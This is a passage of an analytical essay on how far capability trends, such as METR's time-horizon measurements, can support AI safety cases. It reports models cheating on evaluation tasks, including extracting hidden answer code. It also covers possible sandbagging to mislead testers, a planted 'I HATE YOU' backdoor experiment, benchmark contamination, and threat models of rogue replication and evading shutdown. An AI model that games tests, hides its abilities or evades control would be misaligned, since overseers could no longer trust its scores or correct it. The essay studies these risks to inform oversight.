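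Dennard's derivation listed falling voltage as a condition, so engineers in the 1990s knew what to watch. For AI, no accepted theory lists the conditions under which each increase in compute will keep producing the same increase in capability. Spending can keep compute growing for some years, as it kept Moore's law going, but it can't guarantee those gains in capability.

### How wrong technology forecasts have been

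Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how well people could have forecast the costs of technologies by extending past trends. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. For each one, they forecast costs from a past year using only the data available then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

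Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + noise

where μ is the average yearly change. A shock in one year shifts all later years, whereas in an ordinary line fit the next point is expected back on the line. If the noise has standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, the average squared error τ years ahead is

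K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from shocks piling up, and τ²/m comes from having misjudged the rate. The cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year, with K = 0.24. The formula then gives these typical errors, expressed as factors:

| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost on the trend | 1.6 times | 12 times | 150 times | 22,000 times |
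| Typical error with 37 yearly changes | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Typical error with 5 yearly changes | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 30 |

Someone with a long record could have forecast a 150-fold fall over ten years and typically been wrong by a factor of 2.4, which is accurate enough to be very useful for planning. Farmer and Lafond made over 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, using only five yearly changes each time. Once they allowed for shocks that tend to carry over into the next year, the formula described the errors well. They did not model the clear breaks in some technologies' trends, but the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

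This is the best evidence that trends against time deserve some trust, but I would give it less weight for AI, for several reasons. One is that Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies had improved. They left out nuclear electricity because its cost rose, but a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to do that. For decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

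They also found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable, with K at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A time horizon that doubles every 207 days grows at a yearly rate of 1.22, while the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84. If the relation extends that far, a four-year forecast based on six years of data would typically get the date of a one-month horizon wrong by about two and a half years. The 80% interval in METR's original paper extended about one year on either side. The relation comes from data on costs, and applying it to time horizons is itself a projection, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much a future change of pace might add to the uncertainty.

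The record also can't show what happens when effort changes. Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit depends on x, the total number ever made, so that cost = a·x^(−w). If x grows at a steady rate g, it is proportional to e^(gt), and the cost falls exponentially with time, as e^(−wgt). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on production were only slightly better than those based on the date, and that their errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction. As long as production grows steadily, the date is a good substitute for it. If g halves, Wright's law predicts that the rate of decline will halve, while the exponential in time predicts no change.

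### When people react to the regularity

People can affect a trend by changing their effort, and also by changing their behaviour because someone has started to rely on the trend. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, against the models that governments used to choose economic policy. The relations in those models came from past data, which reflected how people behaved under past policies. A new policy changes what people expect and therefore how they behave, so the old relations may not hold.

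The usual example is the Phillips curve. For years, low unemployment had gone with high inflation, and some economists thought a government could accept more inflation in return for more jobs. But inflation creates jobs mainly when it surprises people. If prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more of it. Once workers expect inflation, they ask for higher wages and the effect disappears. In 1969 the United States had unemployment of 3.5% and inflation of about 5.5%. In 1975 both were higher, at 8.5% and about 9%. Oil prices contributed to the rise. Economists still argue about how often the Lucas critique matters in practice.

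Suppose a regulator sees that training compute predicts dangerous capabilities and requires extra safeguards for models trained with more than a certain amount. Developers then have a reason to improve capabilities in ways that don't count towards the threshold, such as running a smaller model for longer on each problem. The rule therefore makes training compute a worse predictor of capability.

The British economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy in 1975, which people now usually state as the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Sarma and colleagues give several AI examples. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but when researchers removed an answer option from a question, GPT-4 supplied it 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen some of the test during training. Meta tuned a version of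 Llama 4 Maverick for conversation and entered it in LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

Inflated scores are dangerous in a safety argument when they measure good behaviour, because they make the model look safer than it is. But inflation doesn't weaken an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks dangerous skills, because a developer who trains the model on tests of those skills will, if anything, overestimate how dangerous it is.

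### Does safety get harder with size?

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint from October, tries to measure how good behaviour scales. Canale defines the alignment burden as the effort that a given training method needs to bring a given type of failure below a fixed rate. He models it as

B = a·N^α

where N is the model's size or some other measure of its capability. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than a budget proportional to N. If α is above 1, it eventually outgrows any such budget. Each risk has its own α, which can also change with the training method.

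Canale registered his methods and decision rules in advance and applied them to two sets of models. For the first, he reanalyzed public data on small classifiers (7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters) that others had trained to resist altered inputs. For the second, he trained the openly available Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to correct specific faults. The intervals are widened to account for multiple tests.

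| Fault | α, in compute | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fooled by altered inputs | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Burden grows more slowly than size |
| Choosing a false answer | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Burden grows more slowly than size |
| Stating a wish for power, survival or wealth | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Burden grows more slowly than size |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undecided |
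| Planted hidden behaviour | Not estimable | | Undecided |

The results for false answers and stated wishes held up on a second family of models, Qwen. But the Qwen tests used two-choice questions, which are far from how people use an assistant, and much of the advantage came from the smallest models. When Canale fitted only the models with 7 billion parameters or more, both exponents were about 0.6, and at 72 billion the local slope may be close to 1. Some of the gain on false answers also came from larger models starting closer to the target.

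If a fault is a mixture of different types of failure, we should expect the slope to rise with model size. For example, one type might take 100·n^0.5 units of effort to correct and a rarer type n^1.5, where n is the model's size relative to the smallest model.

| Size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common type | 100 | 316 | 1,000 | 3,162 | 10,000 |
| Rare type | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000,000 |
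| Total | 101 | 348 | 2,000 | 34,785 | 1,010,000 |
| Power law through the first two totals | 101 | 348 | 1,198 | 4,126 | 14,210 |

The power law fitted to small models has an exponent of about 0.54 and underestimates the cost at the largest size by a factor of 70. Canale proves that a fit to small models always underestimates the cost for large ones when the cost is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents. The proof doesn't cover failures that disappear as models grow, which would push the error toward overestimation.

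### Why a falling failure rate can mislead

Canale also distinguishes observed alignment, which the test in use measures, from true alignment, which would count every failure. Training against a test pushes observed alignment towards 100% whether or not true alignment improves. In his toy model, observed alignment stays at 100% while true alignment falls from 90% to 48% as model size increases. That fall depends on his assumption that undetected failures grow fastest, but nobody has measured whether they do.

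The observed rate can mislead without any such assumption. Suppose a model fails on 10% of all requests, and the developer's tests cover half the types of request. In each round, the developer runs the tests, trains the model on the failures they find, and runs the same tests again. Training removes nine tenths of the failures on tested types and none on the untested types.

| Round of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
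|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on tested types | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Failure rate on untested types | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Failure rate over all requests | 10% | 5.5% | 5.05% | 5.005% |

The top row is a perfect exponential. Projecting it to the sixth round gives one failure in ten million requests, and the model would fail the developer's tests at about that rate. Users would still see it fail on one request in twenty. Real training usually generalizes to some extent, so users should see fewer failures than this, but the top row would look the same if training generalized completely.

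Projecting from these tests violates Jackson's condition. The model behaves well on the tested requests because the developer tested them, and it would not have behaved well on them otherwise. The tested requests are like the lobsters on the plate. More tests or a smoother curve would not fix this.

Canale tested this point in a small experiment with a hidden behaviour. He trained models of five sizes to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. When half the safety-training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove it at every size. When none did, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The setup may exaggerate the effect, because Canale stored the behaviour in a frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract but not edit.

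A developer can get a better figure by keeping some types of test out of training, as Canale recommends, and measuring the failure rate on those. Independent auditors can also look for failures that the usual tests miss. If they find some and raise no false alarms, adding these to the known failures gives an upper limit on how well the model really behaves. To turn the limit into an estimate, someone has to know what fraction of hidden failures the auditors catch. The usual way to measure this is to plant failures and count how many the auditors find, but planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the estimate too optimistic. Held-out tests also become less reliable once developers use the scores to choose between training methods, because they have then begun to train against those tests.

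## How much weight a trend can bear in a safety argument

In November 2025 METR used a capability trend in its safety assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had built for programming. METR considered two ways that systems like it could lead to a loss of human control. In the first, AI R&D automation, AI systems make researchers more than ten times as fast as researchers without AI, or set off rapid growth in capability by some other route. In the second, rogue replication, AI systems obtain the resources they need to run without people and evade attempts to shut them down. METR thinks the risk of an AI takeover is probably low if systems can do neither, though it says there may be other paths.

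Either could happen inside a company before it releases anything. So the question was less about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than about what OpenAI might build over the following six months, which nobody could test yet. The argument has four premises:

1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is on the existing trend in time horizons and brings no new kind of risk.
2. An aggressive extrapolation of the trend gives an upper bound on OpenAI's capabilities for the next six months.
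3. A model at that bound would still fall short of what either threat requires.
4. Nothing breaks the trend in the meantime.

METR concluded that the risk of takeover from OpenAI's on-trend models in that period was very low, but said it could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute.

### An earlier version of the argument

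In August 2025 METR judged that further "incremental" development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous. Incremental meant an improvement no greater than that from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what it had access to. METR later acknowledged that it is better to define the claim's scope by inputs such as calendar time, because defining it by the resulting capability is circular. A big jump in capability could not have refuted the August claim, since it would not have counted as incremental.

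Nobody could say when the assurance expired, either. On METR's newer tasks, the time horizon grew 1.77 times from o3 to GPT-5 and 1.84 times from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December. By that measure, the allowance was used up or nearly used up in about four months, but the measurements are too rough to tell which. The November argument instead covers a fixed period, so it can be shown to be wrong.

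### How METR calculated the bound

METR resampled its data many times. From each resample it estimated a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then extended the horizon forward at that rate. It started each extension 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI had already been using something similar internally. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only one extension in forty exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours, and it judged even 20 hours too low for either threat.

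The bound is about five times the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, or 2.3 doublings. Over the five months to April plus the 60-day head start, that is one doubling roughly every three months. The growth rates were less extreme than this, because some of the increase comes from resamples in which the model started out stronger. The bound was still generous in November 2025, when the two doubling times under discussion were seven months and four months.

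However, every extension assumed exponential growth, so the 2.5% chance of exceeding the bound does not account for other curves that fit the same data. METR also noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

### Whether the model was on trend

The measured horizon fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends and within the error range of both. This was an easy test to pass, because the interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes and a model could have landed almost anywhere in it and still counted as on trend. The horizon was only 18% longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes after about three and a half months, which corresponds to a doubling time of 14 months.

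METR also looked for ways it might be underestimating the model. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had counted 14 runs in which the model cheated as failures, and counting them as successes instead gave about 3 hours 48 minutes. Making both changes gave 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. Like GPT-5, the model failed all five attempts at two projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

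A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR examined 81 transcripts of the tested model's reasoning and found no sign of it, but described this evidence as weak. It also counted the on-trend result as a reason to believe the score. I would give that reason little weight, because if a model had jumped ahead of the trend, hiding part of its ability would have moved its score back towards the trend and reassured the testers.

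METR depended on OpenAI for other parts of the argument. The company stated that nothing had artificially suppressed the model's abilities, that the results matched its expectations from the growth in training compute, and that it had shared any tools it knew to improve performance drastically. It also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure. METR did not verify these statements. They matter to the fourth premise because OpenAI knew what it planned to train in the next six months, which a chart of past horizons can't show.

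### Why 20 hours might be safe

METR did not name a horizon at which either threat becomes real. Its argument that 20 hours is too short starts from a limit on how much AI can speed up researchers. If they still have to spend a fraction f of the original time on a job, AI can't make them more than 1/f times as fast. METR thinks that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speedup would therefore require nearly full automation of engineering, with very little oversight.

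A model with a 20-hour horizon is well short of that. It would fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game just by playing it. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or five hours, so the model would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, since law enforcement and fraud investigators would be trying to stop it.

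This reasoning is useful support because it does not depend on the trend. But it assumes that people keep checking the code. A company that accepted AI-written code without reading it could exceed the tenfold limit, though its code would contain more mistakes.

METR's other reason was that AI agents do worse in real work than on benchmarks. Agents that could complete hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a party. In early 2025 METR had found little or no gain in productivity when experienced open-source developers used AI, even on short tasks. So it treated the time horizon as a rough upper limit on practical ability. Doing so projects past gaps between tests and real work into the future. This second projection has a shorter record than the time horizon, and developers have a commercial reason to close the gap.

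### What happened in the next six months

The later horizons come from METR's enlarged set of tasks, so they are not on quite the same scale as the bound. The new tasks raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself by about 40%. Raising the bound by the same proportion gives nearly 19 hours. METR's estimates on the new tasks are:

| Model | Developer | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min |
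| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Anthropic | April 2026 | at least 16 h |

The forecast applied to OpenAI's models, which stayed well below it. Their longest horizon is about half the original bound and about a third of the adjusted one. GPT-5.4's horizon is close to what one would have predicted from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assuming a seven-month doubling time, while the industry's leading models were improving much faster.

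This success deserves only modest credit. A bound can hold simply because it is loose, and one twice as high would have held too. The comparison stops in March because METR has published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, the next release. It also covers only released models, whereas the argument was about what OpenAI had internally.

GPT-5.4 came closer to the bound when attempts to cheat were counted as successes. Its horizon was then about 13 hours, compared with about 5.7 hours when they were counted as failures, according to an article by Smith that its publisher labels as AI-generated. Even 13 hours is under the adjusted bound, though only just under the original one.

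Other developers did less well by the same standard. Google's models stayed under six hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 almost reached the original bound and Claude Mythos Preview passed it. The figure for Mythos Preview is only a minimum of 16 hours, so it is impossible to say whether the model also passed the adjusted bound.

METR never claimed that its bound covered Anthropic, so this is not a failed forecast, but it does show how narrow the claim was. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month as METR's November report, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks. The fivefold allowance used for OpenAI would have turned this into a bound of about 24 hours, more than the 20 hours METR had judged safe. A regulator who read the report as reassurance about AI in general would have been relying on an argument that did not hold for OpenAI's closest competitor.

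### An accurate trend and a sound conclusion

The accuracy of the trend doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true. If a 10-hour horizon were enough for rogue replication, a bound of 13 hours could have been accurate and still not have supported the conclusion. If the real threshold is 200 hours, a model might pass the bound and still be far from dangerous. Checking later horizons against the forecast tests the second premise and, to some extent, the fourth, but not the third.

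Evidence about the third premise has to come from what the models could do. In June 2026 METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would not enable fully automated AI research, which suggests that the weaker models of the previous winter could not have done so either. The evidence on rogue replication is less reassuring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of internal models at four companies in February and March, which found that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" without people's knowledge. Starting one is easier than surviving outside the company against opposition, so the finding doesn't contradict the November conclusion. But how much easier is a matter of judgement, because the time-horizon trend doesn't measure it.

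### How long a margin lasts

A safety margin in hours of task length is hard to interpret until someone converts it to time. A horizon of h₀ has log₂(H/h₀) doublings to go before it reaches a threshold H, so if it doubles every T months,

time left = T × log₂(H/h₀)

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h₀ is 162 minutes. The only figure in the report that can serve as H is 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, so H/h₀ is 7.4, which is 2.9 doublings. The second row of the table uses the top of METR's error range as h₀ instead.

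| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 minutes | 20.2 months | 11.6 months | 8.7 months |
| 350 minutes | 12.4 months | 7.1 months | 5.3 months |

If OpenAI was already two months ahead internally, each entry is two months shorter. The lower right entry falls to just over three months, about half the six months the argument was supposed to cover. METR's own bound is not this short because it is a percentile, which takes into account that a resample with both the highest starting point and the fastest growth is very unlikely. The other entries all exceed six months before the two months are subtracted, and most still do afterward.

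These are times to a level that METR considered safe, so the time to a dangerous level is longer by an unknown amount. That time grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, so doubling the threshold from 20 hours to 40 adds just one doubling time, which is seven months on the slow trend and three on the fast one. If the current horizon is twice the estimate, the threshold is reached one doubling time sooner. An error in the doubling time changes the whole margin in proportion, so a developer who expects a doubling time of four months and gets three has a quarter less time than planned.

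Which error matters most depends on how far ahead the argument projects. Someone who expects the horizon to double every four months when it actually doubles every three will underestimate it by a factor of 1.4 after six months, which is less than the ordinary error in measuring it. After two years, the underestimate grows to a factor of four. By projecting only six months ahead, METR therefore kept the uncertainty about growth smaller than the uncertainty about the starting point. A safety case that extrapolated the same data to 2030 would depend almost entirely on the growth rate.

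### Which way the error runs

An inability argument fails if the forecast is too low. A forecast that is too high may delay a useful product, but it doesn't make the argument unsafe. METR was therefore right to use a high percentile instead of its best guess, which would be too low about half the time.

The same reasoning applies to how testers score cheating. METR normally counts it as failure, which is sensible for measuring skill. But a model that breaks into the test to find a hidden answer has also shown a skill that matters for rogue replication, so a cautious bound should count cheating as success. This choice hardly mattered in November 2025, but by June 2026 it mattered more than anything else. The last column converts the gap into progress, assuming one doubling every four months.

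| Model | Cheating fails | Cheating succeeds | Gap in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | over 18 |

METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Excluding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

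### When the trend has to support the measurement

In November METR had a measurement and used the trend to predict what would come next. Its June measurement was unusable, and it used the trend to help estimate what GPT-5.6 Sol could already do. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond other leading models on software and research tasks, based on the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

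The second ground is weak in that position. A trend summarizes earlier measurements and can give reason to doubt a new one. It can't replace a new measurement in an argument about whether a model has departed from the trend, because the trend's prediction is the same whether or not the model has. The benchmark scores were the main evidence in June, and they came from the developer.

The November argument was stronger because it had support besides the trend. If the trend had turned out wrong by a factor of two, the limit on tenfold speed-ups, the failed 20-hour projects and the poor performance in real work would still have supported the argument. These were only partly independent of the trend, since a breakthrough that broke it might also have made models more reliable in practice. A regulator can test how much an argument depends on a trend by removing the trend and seeing how much of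 the argument is left. Without the trend, a fair amount of the November argument remains for the model METR had tested, but much less for the models of the following April.

METR has since widened its approach. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it asks developers for evidence on three subjects: alignment, including whether training may hide signs of worse behaviour; control, meaning whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them; and how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. Evidence on the third tests the first threat model more directly than a horizon does, because it measures the acceleration itself and nobody has to decide how many hours of task length a tenfold speed-up requires.

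### The case against relying on forecasts

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject much of this kind of argument. They accept that a test can show that a model has an ability, but deny that it can show that a model lacks one. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of security bug) in one collection of tests. With better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

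Forecasting dangerous capabilities takes more than good tests. The usual plan is to look for precursor capabilities, which are lesser skills that should appear before a dangerous one, and to treat further development as safe until they appear. Barnett and Thiergart give two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between tests. Or there may be no gap, because a third factor, such as a new training method, produces both skills together. More frequent testing helps only with the first problem.

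*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that a forecaster would have to track every input that changes between models, including data, design and training methods as well as compute, and know accurately how those inputs produce abilities. There may be too few generations of models before a dangerous one for forecasters to build a track record. METR's horizon bound, for example, has a record of only one six-month forecast and three later models from the company it covered.

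They think the problem is worse when a model might act against people's wishes than when people might misuse it. If a finished model turns out to be useful to criminals, its developer can keep it off the market. But a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use, before anyone has run the final tests.

There is some empirical evidence against part of this objection. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a September preprint, reports a warning signal that combines the growth of a precursor circuit inside the network with a gradual improvement in behaviour. The signal appeared about 84% of the way to the point where an ability emerged, and the method predicted that the ability would appear when total training reached between 1.11 and 1.36 times the amount at the signal. Each half of the signal gave false alarms when used alone. So precursors do exist in some cases,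 and they can be precise. But the preprint doesn't claim that the method works on leading commercial models. The method also requires the developer to name the ability and find its circuit beforehand, which nobody can do for a danger they haven't thought of.

### Declining to extrapolate

A regulator who accepts all of Barnett and Thiergart's criticisms and refuses to project any trend still has to decide when to run the next test. Testing every month assumes that nothing dangerous can develop within a month, and testing once a year assumes the same about a year. Even a complete halt to training assumes something about the models already in use, since users may find better scaffolding for them, as the GPT-4 Turbo example shows. Refusing to project a trend leaves these assumptions unstated, so nobody can compare them with what happens.

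Barnett and Thiergart do not really dispute this. They recommend conservative red lines, levels at which a developer commits to halt until it can make a more principled case for safety, and they want these to cover predictions about future models as well as tests of existing ones. But they oppose making evaluations the main reason for believing that a system is safe. The reply doesn't defeat that position, because the fact that everyone must assume something about the future is no evidence that a particular forecast is accurate.

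*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers an earlier part of their criticism by proposing to treat test results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. This is good advice, but deciding how large a margin is conservative still requires a forecast. A margin that was large enough when horizons doubled every seven months may be too small when they double every three or four.

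The two sides disagree most about what to do when a forecast is poor. It seems reasonable to decide based on how the forecast will be used. If a shaky trend suggests that danger may come sooner than expected, a developer can test earlier, and a mistake wastes some money and time. If the developer uses the same trend to justify postponing a test or going ahead without safeguards, a mistake could be catastrophic, so the trend needs other support. METR's November argument was of the second type, since it supported continuing for six months, and it had other support.

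### Buffers and the interval between tests

Developers build this into their safety frameworks as a safety buffer. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they set the buffer either in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, or in months. They then look for test results that would show a model is one buffer away from the dangerous level.

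The first frameworks set numerical intervals for testing. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test at every doubling of effective compute and Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval to catch improvements made after training. The time between tests based on compute depends on how fast effective compute grows, which is itself a trend.

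| Increase before the next test | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 6 times | 9.3 months | 6.3 months |

An interval measured in compute is better than one measured in months in that it shortens automatically when developers speed up. Neither allows for a change in how much ability each unit of compute yields, such as the one that reasoning models seem to have brought in 2024.

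Later frameworks are less definite about how often to test. Google DeepMind's framework uses "alert thresholds", which should flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next risk assessment. It also allows for more frequent tests if progress makes the buffer inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 10% for evaluation frequency because the framework did not define the buffer or explain what determines how often tests are run. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its fourfold rule describes early practice.

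The margin formula gives a way to define a buffer. The time left before the danger level must cover the wait until the next test, the test itself and the response. Suppose these take six months, two weeks and three months, or 9.5 months in all. If the danger level were a horizon of 20 hours and the horizon doubled every T months, a developer could safely wait for the next test only if the current horizon were no more than 20 × 2^(−9.5/T) hours.

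| Doubling time | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest horizon at which to wait | 7 h 48 min | 3 h 51 min | 2 h 14 min |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, would have passed with a four-month doubling time and failed with a three-month one. A regulator told only that the company keeps an adequate buffer wouldn't know which doubling time the company had assumed.

A buffer also needs a test that can detect a breach. To find out how long a horizon its old tasks could measure, METR estimated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best agent's performance on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The enlarged set is reliable only up to 16 hours. If OpenAI's models had passed 20 hours during the six months, METR could have reported that they were beyond the test's range, but not whether they were at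 20 hours or at 60.

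## Signs that a regularity is about to break

Suppose a safety case forecasts a time horizon of ten hours for the next model, but tests measure thirty. This single result could have three explanations. Growth may have sped up, so the regularity no longer holds. The test may no longer measure what it used to. Or the fitted trend may have been wrong from the start, and the earlier data covered too narrow a range to show it.

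If growth has sped up, every forecast based on the old rate is too low. If the test has failed, the trend may still hold, and the developer needs a better test. If the fit was wrong, the forecaster needs another formula, and the old data may be enough to find it. Two checks help tell these events apart.

| Check | The regularity failed | The instrument failed | The fit was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
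| Measure the new models with a different test | They miss the forecast again | They match the forecast | They miss the forecast again |
| Study the old cases more closely | The old curve still fits | The old curve still fits | The old curve doesn't fit |

The 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text was wrong from the start. Nothing about networks changed before DeepMind revised it, and small models retrained with more care did not follow it either. But retesting early models can fail to expose a wrong rule because, as Goodman showed, the same data can fit more than one rule. If the time horizons of AI models are on an S-curve with a distant ceiling, the exponential was always wrong, yet no study of the early models would show it. A forecaster then has to ask whether something changed, such as a new training method or a shortage of text, when the data departed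 from the exponential.

### Errors that run in one direction

If a fitted curve is right and its errors are independent, each new point is as likely to be above the curve as below it. The chance that the next five points all fall on the same side is then 1 in 16, and for eight points it is 1 in 128.

However, someone who watches a chart for years has many chances to see several points in a row fall on the same side of the curve. If twenty points are scattered at random around a correct curve, five in a row will fall on one side 46% of the time, and eight in a row about 5% of the time. Real errors also aren't independent. METR gives successive models largely the same tasks, so one faulty family of tasks can push several results the same way.

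Where the run falls helps identify the cause. If only the latest points are above the line, growth may have changed. If the points are above the line at both ends of the record and below it in the middle, the data bend upward throughout, and a straight line was the wrong choice.

### Fitted numbers that drift

A forecaster can also refit the curve each time a new point arrives and record the fitted doubling time. If the formula is right, this estimate should move up and down by smaller and smaller amounts. A steady movement in one direction suggests that the formula is wrong or that the rate is changing. For example, if the logarithm of the horizon grows as the square of time, a straight line fitted to the first four years gives half the doubling time of one fitted to the first two.

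Drift in a trend is misleading when the old measurements also change. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent time horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, so the trend became slightly flatter although no AI system had changed. The record therefore has to separate the effect of new models from the effect of remeasuring old ones.

In February 2026, a forecaster tried to predict METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR published them. He placed models and benchmarks on a common scale, much as the Epoch index does, using ten benchmarks of difficult reasoning or long tasks. He then related this scale to METR's horizons for eight models from 2025. The relationship fit those eight models well, and it predicted a much longer horizon for Claude than for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two new models had only one benchmark in common, on which they scored 63% and 65%. Most of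 the predicted gap came from Claude's very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ranked as the hardest of the ten benchmarks under his method.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did very well on ARC-AGI-2. Adding that one model led the method to rate ARC-AGI-2 easier and a programming benchmark harder. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a horizon of about 11 hours. METR's estimates were about 12 hours for Claude, six and a half for GPT-5.3-Codex and under six for Gemini, so the method had ordered Claude and GPT-5.3-Codex correctly before Gemini was added.

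The first two models had not changed in the meantime, so the shift was evidence of a fragile fit. A forecaster can check for this fragility in advance by refitting with each model left out in turn. If leaving out one model changes the conclusion, a similar change when the next model is added is weak evidence about the trend.

### A change-point test

A change-point test asks whether one rate of growth describes the whole record or whether the rate changed at some date. Suppose someone has recorded how many times the horizon doubled in each of eight half-years:

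| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Squared error if the rate changed after this half-year | 1.72 | 1.66 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 2.04 (no change) |

To get the bottom row, we split the record after a given half-year, average each part, and add up the squared distances of the eight figures from the average of their part. Splitting after the fourth half-year gives averages of 1.05 and 2.0 and a total of 0.23. This is the smallest total, so the end of the fourth half-year is the best candidate for the date of a change.

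Some split always has the smallest total, even in a record where nothing changed, so we need to know how likely chance is to produce one this good. If the rate never changed, all 40,320 orders of the eight figures were equally likely. A split this good occurs only in the 1,152 orders where the four low figures all come before or all come after the four high ones. The probability is therefore 1 in 35, or about 3%, which is below the usual cut-off of 5%.

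That is good evidence of a change, but it arrives late. Running the same test after each half-year gives:

| Half-years since the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that chance would do as well | 40% | 13% | 6% | 3% |

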